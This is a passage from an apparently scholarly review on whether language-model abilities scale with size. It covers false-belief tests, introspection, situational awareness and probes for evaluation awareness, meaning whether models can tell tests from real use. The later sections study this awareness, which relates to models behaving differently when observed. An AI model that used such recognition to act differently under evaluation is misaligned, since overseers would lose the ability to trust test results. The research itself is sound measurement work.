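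For harmful uses, the important threshold may come earlier than exact-match scores suggest. In a test that allows one attempt, a model with 80% reliability per step would complete a 20-step attack only 1.2% of the time, which looks like failure on a chart. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, and needs only one to work, would have about a 69% chance of success.

### Checking a claimed jump

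When a score requires several things to be right at once, a small improvement in each can produce a large jump in the score. Taking the corresponding root of the score, as with Kosinski's eighth root, shows how small that improvement could have been. The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

Evidence of a jump requires at least two model sizes on each side, since otherwise there is no ordinary step to compare it with. The models should also come from one family. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit a sudden transition but states that its range of models is too limited to establish one. The same requirements apply to Hanna and Ameisen's report of successful planning in Qwen 3 at 14 billion parameters.

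The third check is whether anyone repeated the training with different seeds. Researchers rarely do this for large models, but a lucky run is less likely if several neighbouring sizes or checkpoints all show the ability. The fourth is whether the jump moves to a different model size when researchers compare answer probabilities instead of asking for a written answer. If it does, part of the jump comes from the demands of the test.

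The last check is to look for a continuous score on the same answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends this, along with a search for internal measures that change before the visible jump. The table applies the five checks to four of the cases above.

| Check | GPT-3 arithmetic | False-belief tasks, 20% to 75% | MMLU tipping point at a loss of 2.2 | MMLU in retrained Qwen 2.5 |
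|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | All digits must match | All eight versions must be right | One of four options | One of four options |
| Sizes | Four, with a 26-fold gap below the largest | Size of the best model unknown | Three, with many checkpoints | Two |
| Training runs | One per size | One per model | One per size | 80 partial restarts per mixture |
| Format | Write the number | Continue the story | Multiple choice | Multiple choice |
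| Continuous score | Smooth improvement | Only for a few examples | Bend remains | Two groups remain |
| Verdict | Mostly scoring | Undecided | Real bend, perhaps partly due to format | Real split, mostly in learning the format |

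## Does theory of mind improve with model size?

Larger language models generally score higher on theory-of-mind tests overall, but they can do worse on some parts. Two studies from 2026 gave the same 192 false-belief passages to open models of many sizes. In both, overall accuracy rose with size. The second also found that larger models did worse on the half of the passages in which the character knows where the object is.

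### The 192 passages

Trott and colleagues took the passages from an experiment that several of them published in 2023. In each of the 12 stories, the character either sees the move (a true belief) or misses it (a false belief), and the versions balance the order of the two places. The last sentence also varies, so the story about David's wine ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

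A model that always names the old location, the new location or the most recently mentioned one will score exactly 50%. In the 2023 experiment, 613 people each completed one passage, and about 82.7% answered correctly.

### One slope for 41 models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They checked whether each model gave the old location higher log-odds when the character had missed the move. Fourteen models showed a statistically significant effect in this direction after correction for the 41 tests. The test is strict, and with only 12 stories it could easily miss a small effect in the other 27 models.

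Post-trained versions of OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, which is about the level of the GPT-3 model in the 2023 experiment. The base version was also among the best. A regression on all 41 models predicted accuracy from the logarithms of parameter count and token count and from whether the model had post-training. Only parameter count had a clear effect, the gain of about 8 points per tenfold increase mentioned earlier, with a standard error of 2 points. Together, the three factors explained 44% of the variation in accuracy.

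As Trott and colleagues describe it, the regression has no term for family, so the 8 points may include differences between developers. The token count removes some of these differences, because models in the same family usually have similar token counts, but it can't account for better-filtered text or a better training method. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 appear to supply only one size each to the main sample (2 and 8 billion parameters), so they affect the pooled slope without giving evidence about size within a family. The base and post-trained versions of a model share most of their training, so the standard error is probably too small.

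Some results don't follow the trend. OLMo 2 13B did better than OLMo 2 32B. In a supplementary test of several larger models, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored highest, at 73.4%. The pooled slope predicts that a 70B model should score about 6 points higher than a 13B model. These results are only weak evidence against the slope, because the top score among 41 models was probably partly luck, but they are a reason not to extrapolate the line to human accuracy.

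Trott and colleagues don't report a separate slope for each family. The second study makes it possible to calculate one for OLMo 2.

### Better on false belief, worse on true belief

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the passages to 17 models of up to 70 billion parameters, from six families. Their regression uses a separate baseline for each family version, such as Llama 3.1 or OLMo 3. They also searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found none of the passages, so those models can't have memorised the answers.

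They report that each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05. At that rate, another 10 billion parameters would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 62%. The regression measures size in billions instead of on a logarithmic scale, so it treats the step from 1 to 11 billion parameters as equal to the step from 60 to 70 billion. It also lets the effect of size differ between types of passage, so the 0.05 probably describes base models on false-belief passages with "thinks", where size helps most, and not the whole test. Larger models did worse on true-belief passages.

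The OLMo 2 results show how this happens. The first four rows of the table give Kouwenhoven and colleagues' accuracy figures at the end of the main pretraining stage, each based on 48 passages. The other rows are calculated from these.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, action verb | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
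| True belief, action verb | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |
| How often the model names the old location | 26% | 23% | 60% | 68% |
| Sensitivity to what the character saw (points) | 3 | 15 | 28 | 46 |

A straight line through the four averages rises by about 13.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The standard error from the choice of questions is a little over 3 points, so that choice alone is unlikely to explain the rise. However, the 13-billion and 32-billion models also trained on more text, so some of the slope comes from the extra data. The 1-billion and 7-billion models trained on about the same amount of text, and the slope between them is 6.7 points per tenfold increase. Their scores differ by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance.

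### What counts as an improvement?

OLMo 2 gains about 43 points on false-belief passages and loses about 15 on true-belief passages for each tenfold increase in size. Neither figure is a good measure of theory of mind, because a model that always named the old location would score 100% on false-belief passages and 0% on true-belief passages without tracking anyone's beliefs.

It is more useful to ask how much more often a model names the old location when the character missed the move:

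sensitivity = P(old location, given a false belief) − P(old location, given a true belief)

For OLMo 2 32B, sensitivity is 91% − 45%, or 46 points. Sensitivity rises at every step in size, so the larger models are better at telling the two situations apart. They also name the old location more often in general, which raises their false-belief scores and lowers their true-belief scores. The decline on true belief therefore doesn't mean that larger models are worse at tracking what David saw. Human accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 65 points, so even the largest OLMo 2 model is well below human level.

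Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, which credits a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well whether the belief is true or false. This is a sensible safeguard against one-sided answers, but it may be slightly too strict, since adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder, while young children find the false-belief passages harder. The bias is large enough to matter in practice, since OLMo 2 32B is wrong about David almost two-thirds of the time when he has watched the move and the sentence contains "thinks".

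The two studies differ on which OLMo 2 model is best. Trott and colleagues put the 13-billion-parameter model ahead, while in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures the 32-billion-parameter model leads by about 9 points, which is less than two standard errors. The studies also used different checkpoints, and only Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected word probabilities for cases where the model was starting a longer word. Readers can therefore conclude little from the order of these two neighbouring sizes.

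### The effect of "thinks"

The word "thinks" makes models more likely to answer with the old location, whether or not David saw the move. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' regression, replacing "thinks" with an action verb lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.11 on false-belief passages and raises them by about 0.96 on true-belief passages. If accuracy with "thinks" were 50% on both, the replacement would lower it to 25% on false-belief passages and raise it to 72% on true-belief passages.

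There is a plausible linguistic explanation. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Alex is wrong. A model trained on many such sentences could learn that what follows "thinks" is often false, and in these stories the false answer is the old location.

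Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" also affects people, and that the size of its effect was close to the middle of the range for the 41 models. Being influenced by "thinks" is therefore compatible with good theory of mind. The main difference between people and models is that what the character saw had a larger effect on people than on any model.

It is unclear whether the word "thinks" affects larger models more. Trott and colleagues found that the effect grew with size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who gave each family version its own baseline, found it about equally strong at all sizes. A straight line would fit their OLMo 2 figures poorly, since "thinks" raises the share of old-location answers by 3 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 42 at 7 billion, 55 at 13 billion and 27 at 32 billion.

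Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the cause directly by changing the activations inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the final sentence, which used "thinks" in one and an action verb in the other. For each pair, they recorded the model's activations at the last token and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting list of numbers, a "think vector", represents how the difference in wording changes the activations. They could then add this vector to the activations while the model read an action-verb passage, or subtract it while the model read a "thinks" passage. To avoid giving away the answer, they built the vector for each story from the other 11 stories.

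The changes worked best in layers 10 to 12 and mostly had the expected effects. Adding the vector to action-verb passages raised accuracy on false belief and lowered it on true belief. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages did the reverse. Unexpectedly, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model was already near its maximum score and the addition only disrupted it.

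This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the passage stays the same and only the model's internal activity changes. But "thinks the wine is in the" and "goes to get the wine from the" differ in more than one word, so the vector may also represent the difference between having a belief and fetching something. The researchers note that other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume", still need testing. The experiment explains the bias at 7 billion parameters but not why it changes with size, because they steered only one model.

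### How the pattern develops during training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 checkpoints from the pretraining of each OLMo 2 model. The gap between false and true belief appeared during pretraining, so post-training can't be its original cause. It also took much longer to develop than basic grammar. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Its scores on those passages kept fluctuating after that.

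*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 checkpoints with Pythia models of roughly matching sizes. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its trillions of training tokens. Only the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so late in pretraining. In the regression, the benefit of more parameters grew with the number of tokens a model had been trained on.

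The two kinds of failure look more alike when the models are compared by training compute. By the 6ND estimate, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia and OLMo 2 1B each took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, while OLMo 2 7B took about 1.7 × 10²³. The Pythia model had many more parameters than OLMo 2 1B but was trained on much less text. Compute may not be the only cause of the failures, because Pythia's training text and method were also different. Still, flat scores across Pythia sizes are poor evidence about models trained on 10 or more times as much text.

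The OLMo 2 13B checkpoints also support the idea of a general shift towards the old location. Late in pretraining, accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief passages with "thinks" and, at the same time, rose just as suddenly on false-belief passages with an action verb. If the model had simply become better at tracking beliefs, we would expect both to rise.

Post-training changed this pattern but did not remove it. In the models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, instruction tuning helped most on false-belief passages without the word "thinks", although versions trained to reason at length did worse on these passages. In OLMo 2, training on sample conversations and on preferences between answers helped the smaller models with false belief, while the 32-billion-parameter model became less accurate on true belief. Rivière and colleagues saw a similar gain on false belief in the 13-billion-parameter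 model. A study of only chat versions will therefore find a different trend with size than a study of base models, even within one family.

### Equal size, newer generation

Comparing successive generations of models of the same size is another way to separate the effect of size from other causes. The *CogToM* benchmark (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task, such as understanding false beliefs, hidden emotions and sarcasm, and working out what another person can see. The paper reports results for 22 models, including the chat versions of four Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters each: the original Qwen, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5.

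Tong and colleagues chart the overall scores for these four models but don't give the exact numbers. They report a strong upward trend over time across all 22 models, from between 45% and 55% for Llama 2 models in 2023 to above 80% for the best models of late 2025. Size can't explain all of the differences between models, since Qwen 2.5 7B outscored both Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with several times as many total parameters.

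However, models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute. Training data grew from 3 or 4 trillion tokens for Qwen 1.5 7B to 7 trillion for Qwen 2 7B and about 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5 7B, so compute rose by a factor of 4.5 to 6 from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5. The developers also changed the text mixture and the post-training. A gain across the generations therefore shows that parameter count isn't the only cause of improvement, but it doesn't separate the effect of more compute from that of a better text mixture and post-training.

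The question format may inflate the gain. Models answer every CogToM question with the letter of one of four options, a format that favoured newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments. Giving the four Qwen models the same multiple-choice practice would show how much of their gain remains. The top of the ranking may also be biased, because GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items from human examples. People checked the items, but the wording may still suit GPT-5.1 and models trained on similar text.

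CogToM also compares models of different sizes within a generation. Llama 2 13B did better than Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 72B did better than Qwen 2.5 7B.

Progress on the benchmark has also been uneven across social abilities. On tasks about what other people can perceive, median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though people agreed on nearly all of the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but 62% on judging whether someone can know about something they haven't seen, a task children typically master at an early age. An overall theory-of-mind score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers include.

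### Do these tests measure theory of mind?

The most common objection is that models pass false-belief tests with shortcuts that fail when the story changes. Tomer Ullman published the classic example in 2023. He changed the story about Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" so that the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn and should not believe the label, but models that had passed the original version still answered that Sam would expect chocolate.

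Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they use two definitions. Under one, a model has theory of mind if it gives the answers that people give. Under the other, it must also reach them by a similar computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can give the right product for every pair of numbers in a test but hasn't learned to multiply and will fail on any pair missing from the table. The standard tests mostly provide evidence about answers, while altered stories are meant to provide evidence about the computation.

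A model could pass for the wrong reason even if it hasn't seen the test. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, "kitchen" is the right answer to where Anne will look, but it is also where forks usually are. Developers of closed models may also train them on published failures, after which the models pass those examples but may still fail on new ones. The same researchers therefore recommend testing open models, which stay the same between tests.

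Failing an altered story isn't conclusive either, because the model may misunderstand transparency rather than belief, as Kosinski also noted. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still better than the models. They warn that as researchers make stories harder, the tests increasingly measure physical reasoning or memory for long passages. This is a good reason to include control questions about transparency alone and to test people on the same stories.

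Judging the effect of size requires knowing whether larger models from the same family are less easily misled. The closest evidence comes from a version of the 192 passages in which Rivière and colleagues replaced David with Marta in the final sentence, so that it began, for example, "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the new location is always right. Yet when the sentence used "thinks", OLMo 2 13B favoured the old location. It also leaned more towards that location when David was away, although the sentence wasn't about him.

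Of all the OLMo 2 and Pythia models in that study, only the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters, made the same error with "thinks". This is evidence against a steady gain in robustness with size, but it doesn't show that the smaller OLMo 2 models understood the story better. The 7-billion-parameter model rarely names the old location in the original passages, and a model that rarely does so will usually be right about Marta without tracking her beliefs. To know which size is more robust, we would need passages in which each shortcut gives the wrong answer.

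Rivière and colleagues also asked simple factual questions about the stories. OLMo 2 13B learned to say where the object was at the start and at the end before it did well on the belief questions, as we would expect if the first ability supports the second. It could also name the person who moved the object, but it tended to give the same name when asked who had put the object in its first location. A model that confuses what David did with what Marta did seems unlikely to work out David's false belief reliably, so the 13B model's good scores may come from several partly separate skills.

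### A game without a story

Tests that don't resemble the standard stories can make it harder for models to rely on familiar shortcuts. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a game in which both must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. Suppose one is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "water" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "water" is a sensible choice because it relates to both. If the baker knows the sailor's profession but the sailor doesn't know the baker's, both should choose "anchor". If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "house", the common word that relates to neither.

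Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most other models chose the expected word together only about 20–30% of the time, compared with about 6% for two players choosing at random. The third situation was hardest, and even Gemini did poorly unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew.

The 14 models included four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four of Gemma 4, but each model played only 30 games per situation. At a success rate of 25%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a very good model from a poor one, but too large to measure a modest effect of size within Gemma 3.

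Rocca and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, the largest Gemma in the study, consistently kept track of who knew what. The typical error in weaker models was to assume the other player knew their private information. This pattern is consistent with larger models doing better, but Gemma 4's design also changes between sizes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself judged the reasoning.

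### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Probes provide evidence that depends less on how a model answers. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B to detect whether a belief was right from the viewpoint of someone who knows all the facts and from that of the story's main character. The probes extracted this information from both models, although accuracy varied between tasks and was generally higher for the all-knowing viewpoint. A model may therefore contain usable information about a character's belief even when it gives the wrong answer.

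Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so this result can't show whether the information becomes clearer with size. A comparison across sizes could also favor larger models, because they usually have more activations, which give a probe more inputs and more chances to fit accidental patterns in a small set of stories. Testing the probe on entirely new stories and giving it the same number of inputs at every size would reduce this advantage. Researchers would still need to change the information inside the network, as in the "thinks" experiment, to find out whether the model uses it to answer.

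## Does self-knowledge improve with model size?

Whether self-knowledge improves with model size depends on which kind researchers test. Larger models are slightly better at telling tests from ordinary use when asked, although much of that skill seems to come from recognising the format of test questions. Researchers also use probes to look for the same distinction inside the network, and in most families the results don't rise steadily with size. Larger models are often better at locating a change researchers have made to their activations, but critics doubt that this shows self-knowledge.

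### Three abilities with one name

Studies of self-knowledge measure at least three abilities: a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, to report an internal state, such as a change in its own activations, and to predict whether its answer to a question will be right. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so a trend in one is weak evidence about the rest.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways a model can show that it recognises a test. In prompted awareness, researchers ask the model to tell tests from real use, while in unprompted awareness, the model raises the possibility of a test in its own reasoning or answer. Most comparisons across model sizes measure prompted awareness or examine the network's internals.

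### Knowing what one knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early comparison of models of different sizes, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were correct. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer without seeing any proposed answer. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that this worked to some degree.

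Larger models can seem to have better self-knowledge just because they know more. Suppose a small model answers 50% of questions correctly and a large one 90%, and both always claim to know the answer. Their claims are right 50% and 90% of the time, yet neither model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An AUROC that compares the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers would be 0.5, or chance level, for both models.

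Even a high AUROC may not require self-knowledge, because anyone can guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the date of an obscure treaty. To rule out this kind of guessing, researchers need to compare the model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider who sees the same question.

Later studies made this comparison for a related ability, predicting one's own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone. It found that models could learn to predict their own answers better than another model could with the same information. But they needed extra training to do this, and they struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models and concluded that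 they do not introspect about their knowledge of grammar, which it measured directly from the probabilities each model gives to sentences.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested mostly commercial models without extra training. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its own answer to a prompt, such as the fifth. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Across families, larger models did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7% over four tasks, while Hermes 4 405B, a model nearly six times as large, averaged 55.8%. Within OpenAI's family, GPT-4o scored higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini (66.3% to 61.5%).

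Scores on such a test are hard to compare across model sizes because each model predicts its own answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer is easier to predict than one whose answers vary. If post-training makes large models' answers more uniform, their scores could rise without any gain in self-knowledge.

### Using facts learned in training

A model's self-knowledge could also come from its training text. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) aimed to forecast when models would develop situational awareness, which includes a model knowing that it is a model and recognising whether it is being tested or is in use. The paper studied a simpler skill that situational awareness seems to require, which is acting on a fact from training that the prompt does not mention.

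The researchers trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked each model to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary question in English. A model passed only if it replied in German. The prompt did not mention German, and the training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

When the training text repeated one description of each chatbot many times, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached at most 6% accuracy, compared with 2% without the training. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description raised its accuracy to 17%. With paraphrases and some worked examples for other chatbots, accuracy rose with model size across four GPT-3 models and two models from Meta's first LLaMA family.

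Some of this rise came from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, such as replying in German, since smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the description. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a description, but they were worse at acting on it. In a harder version that required combining facts from two documents, the best score was only 9%. It came from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the GPT-3 models despite being much smaller than the largest of them.

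This is good evidence that the skill improves with size under fixed training, but only weak evidence about self-knowledge, since the facts were about invented chatbots. The large effect of paraphrasing also shows that how a fact appears in the training text can matter as much as model size.

### How a probe looks for a test

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a more direct measure in 2024, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Most of the probe studies use one part of it, which has 200 requests from tests and 200 from ordinary use. One request is for a lecture on the Critical Path Method, a project-planning technique.

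To build a probe, researchers first need a separate set of examples. The usual set has 203 pairs of short texts, one implying a test and the other implying ordinary use. They record the model's activations for each text at one layer of the network and calculate

v = (average activation for tests) − (average activation for ordinary use)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. The researchers then give the model a new request, measure how far each token's activation lies along v, and average over the tokens to get the request's score.

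Suppose three test requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a test request with an ordinary one, and the test request scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score ordinary requests higher than test requests.

Researchers usually build a probe for each of a network's dozens of layers and report the best result. With 400 items, an AUROC of around 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.025 from the choice of items alone, so a 0.05 gap between two models may be due to chance.

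### The reported power law

Chaudhary and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the probe signal follows a power law, meaning that multiplying model size by a given factor always multiplies the signal by another fixed factor. They presented this as a way to forecast the behaviour of larger models, but the paper shows only a smoothed trend line and gives no exponent, which leaves little basis for forecasting. The power law also can't continue indefinitely, because they measured the signal as the AUROC's distance from 0.5, and that distance can't exceed 0.5.

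The main sample also seems smaller than the 15 models the researchers describe. Outside Qwen, they name only ten, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was an outlier because its signal peaked early, at the third layer.

The choice of chat template, the fixed text and markers placed around a user's message, also affected the results. The researchers tried three templates with GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a much higher peak than the other two. Differences between developers' templates could therefore be mistaken for differences between models.

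Using distance from 0.5 also hides the direction of the result, since AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. There is some reason to treat them alike, because a probe that consistently gets the order wrong has still found a difference between the groups, though not the one it was designed to find. If a direction learned from pairs of short texts gives ordinary requests higher "test" scores than actual tests, it probably reflects some other difference, such as length or style.

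### More sizes, no common trend

Manek tested 11 models with nearly the same method and also asked them directly whether each SAD item came from an evaluation or deployment.

| Model | AUROC of the best probe | Position of the best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
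| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

A straight line fitted to the six Qwen results falls by 0.008 per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of about 0.017 from the choice of items. This is compatible with no trend, or with a small one in either direction. The drop from 0.792 to 0.690 between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three times its own standard error, so the choice of items probably doesn't explain it, though an unlucky training run might.

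The Gemma 2 line falls by 0.15 per tenfold increase, a drop of more than four standard errors. However, the Gemma 2 models were distilled unevenly, so this family is weak evidence about the effect of size.

These results are evidence against a universal power law, as Manek argues, but they include none of the models in Chaudhary and colleagues' main analysis. Manek also says the earlier study typically had one or two model sizes per family, which is true of three families but not of Gemma 3.

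Both studies tested Qwen 2.5, and neither found a steady rise with size in that family. Manek also tested the suspicion that led Chaudhary and colleagues to leave Qwen out, by giving each model the first 60% of a SAD question and comparing its continuation with the real one. Similarity was low for all 11 models, and no higher for Qwen than for the others. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the questions, although they may still have read a lot about AI testing. It therefore looks hard to justify leaving out the family with the most sizes because it didn't fit.

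Manek's measurements also have weaknesses. The paper describes a probe that points from ordinary use towards tests, but its AUROC treats ordinary requests as the ones that should score higher. Taken literally, a result of 0.79 means that ordinary requests usually looked more like tests than the tests did. Manek asks readers to treat the number only as a measure of separation. But the study reports the highest AUROC across layers, not the one furthest from 0.5, so it misses any layer that separates the groups in the other order, such as one with an AUROC of 0.2, which Chaudhary and colleagues' analysis would count as a strong signal.

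Taking the best layer favours deeper models, which have more chances of a high score by luck, but this bias is probably small. If no layer contained any information and the layers were independent, the best of 24 layers would average an AUROC of about 0.56, and the best of 64 about 0.57. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the bias should be even smaller than this.

The position of the best layer may be a bigger problem. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was near the end of the network in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that large models may represent the distinction more abstractly and therefore have it available sooner. But the best layer for Qwen 2.5 14B appears to be the first, and Manek recorded activations at the input to each layer. The first layer's input is just a stored list of numbers for each token, before the network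 has combined any words. A probe there can detect that test requests use different words from ordinary ones, but not that the model has recognised a test, so the model's 0.754 is weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

### A larger study

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) help to settle the dispute in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, which tested 37 open models. They applied the same kind of probe to some of the same SAD questions. For Llama 3.2 they nearly reproduced Manek's numbers, with an AUROC of 0.860 for the 1-billion-parameter chat model and 0.696 for the 3-billion one. For Gemma 2, Manek's AUROC fell between 2 and 9 billion parameters, but theirs rose slightly, from 0.687 to 0.707 in the chat versions and from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base versions.

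Three of the families in their probe results have at least three sizes.

| Family and version | Sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC of the best probe, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 base | 1, 4, 12 | 0.761, 0.772, 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 chat | 1, 4, 12 | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |
| Qwen 2 base | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.753, 0.686, 0.752 |
| Qwen 2 chat | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 |
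| Qwen 3 without written reasoning | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 |

Only the chat versions of Gemma 3 improve with every increase in size, and they make up half of Chaudhary and colleagues' main sample. The rise they saw may well be real for those models, but the base versions of the same sizes show no such rise, which suggests that post-training contributes a lot to it. Together, the three studies suggest that the probe signal has no general relationship with size below about 30 billion parameters. Above that size, almost all the evidence comes from one Llama model.

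The simple probe also seems to miss much of the available information. Nayan and colleagues trained a more flexible probe directly on SAD questions for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on questions it had not seen. So a difference between 0.69 and 0.79 may only show how well one direction, learned from artificial examples, transfers to SAD. The flexible probe doesn't prove that the model recognises tests either, because it may have learned the typical wording of the two groups.

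### What models answer when asked

Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe signal in Manek's study, but its answers were no better than guessing, partly because it is bad at following the instructions. Only 60% of its replies contained a usable answer, and the accuracy figure excludes the rest.

Nayan and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two measures across their models (rank correlation −0.11). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with unprompted remarks about being in a test, prompt by prompt, in six models from 7 to 49 billion parameters. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

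On direct questions, size seems to help a little. Nayan and colleagues gave models 500 chat transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Models of up to 2 billion parameters were near chance, and the best model, Qwen 3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. Human annotators had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Across all models, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

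That slope is pooled, but scores also rise with size within families, though the estimates are imprecise. Qwen 3 rose from 0.667 at 4 billion parameters to 0.675 at 8 billion and 0.714 at 14 billion, a slope of about 0.08 with a standard error of roughly 0.06. Instruction tuning made a larger difference, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. At the pooled rate, matching that gain through size alone would take about 5 to 270 times as many parameters.

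Much of this skill may be sensitivity to format. Test questions often list options or use a formal style, while ordinary requests are casual. Nayan and colleagues therefore used 5,733 prompts that combine each format with each purpose, so that some ordinary requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual chat. On these prompts, the score for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the score for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, one of the smallest in the study, had the best score, 0.622. So there is no sign that larger models do better on the test that best controls for format.

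In spontaneous remarks, evaluation awareness rose with model size in one family but not in another. In Heidari and colleagues' tests, a judge model found at least weak signs of it in 5.4% of answers from Qwen 3 8B and 5.3% from Qwen 3 32B. For OLMo 3, the figures were 3.2% at 7 billion parameters and 6.1% at 32 billion, but that gap appeared late in post-training. After the first stage, which trained the models on sample conversations, the rates were 3.7% for the smaller model and 3.4% for the larger one.

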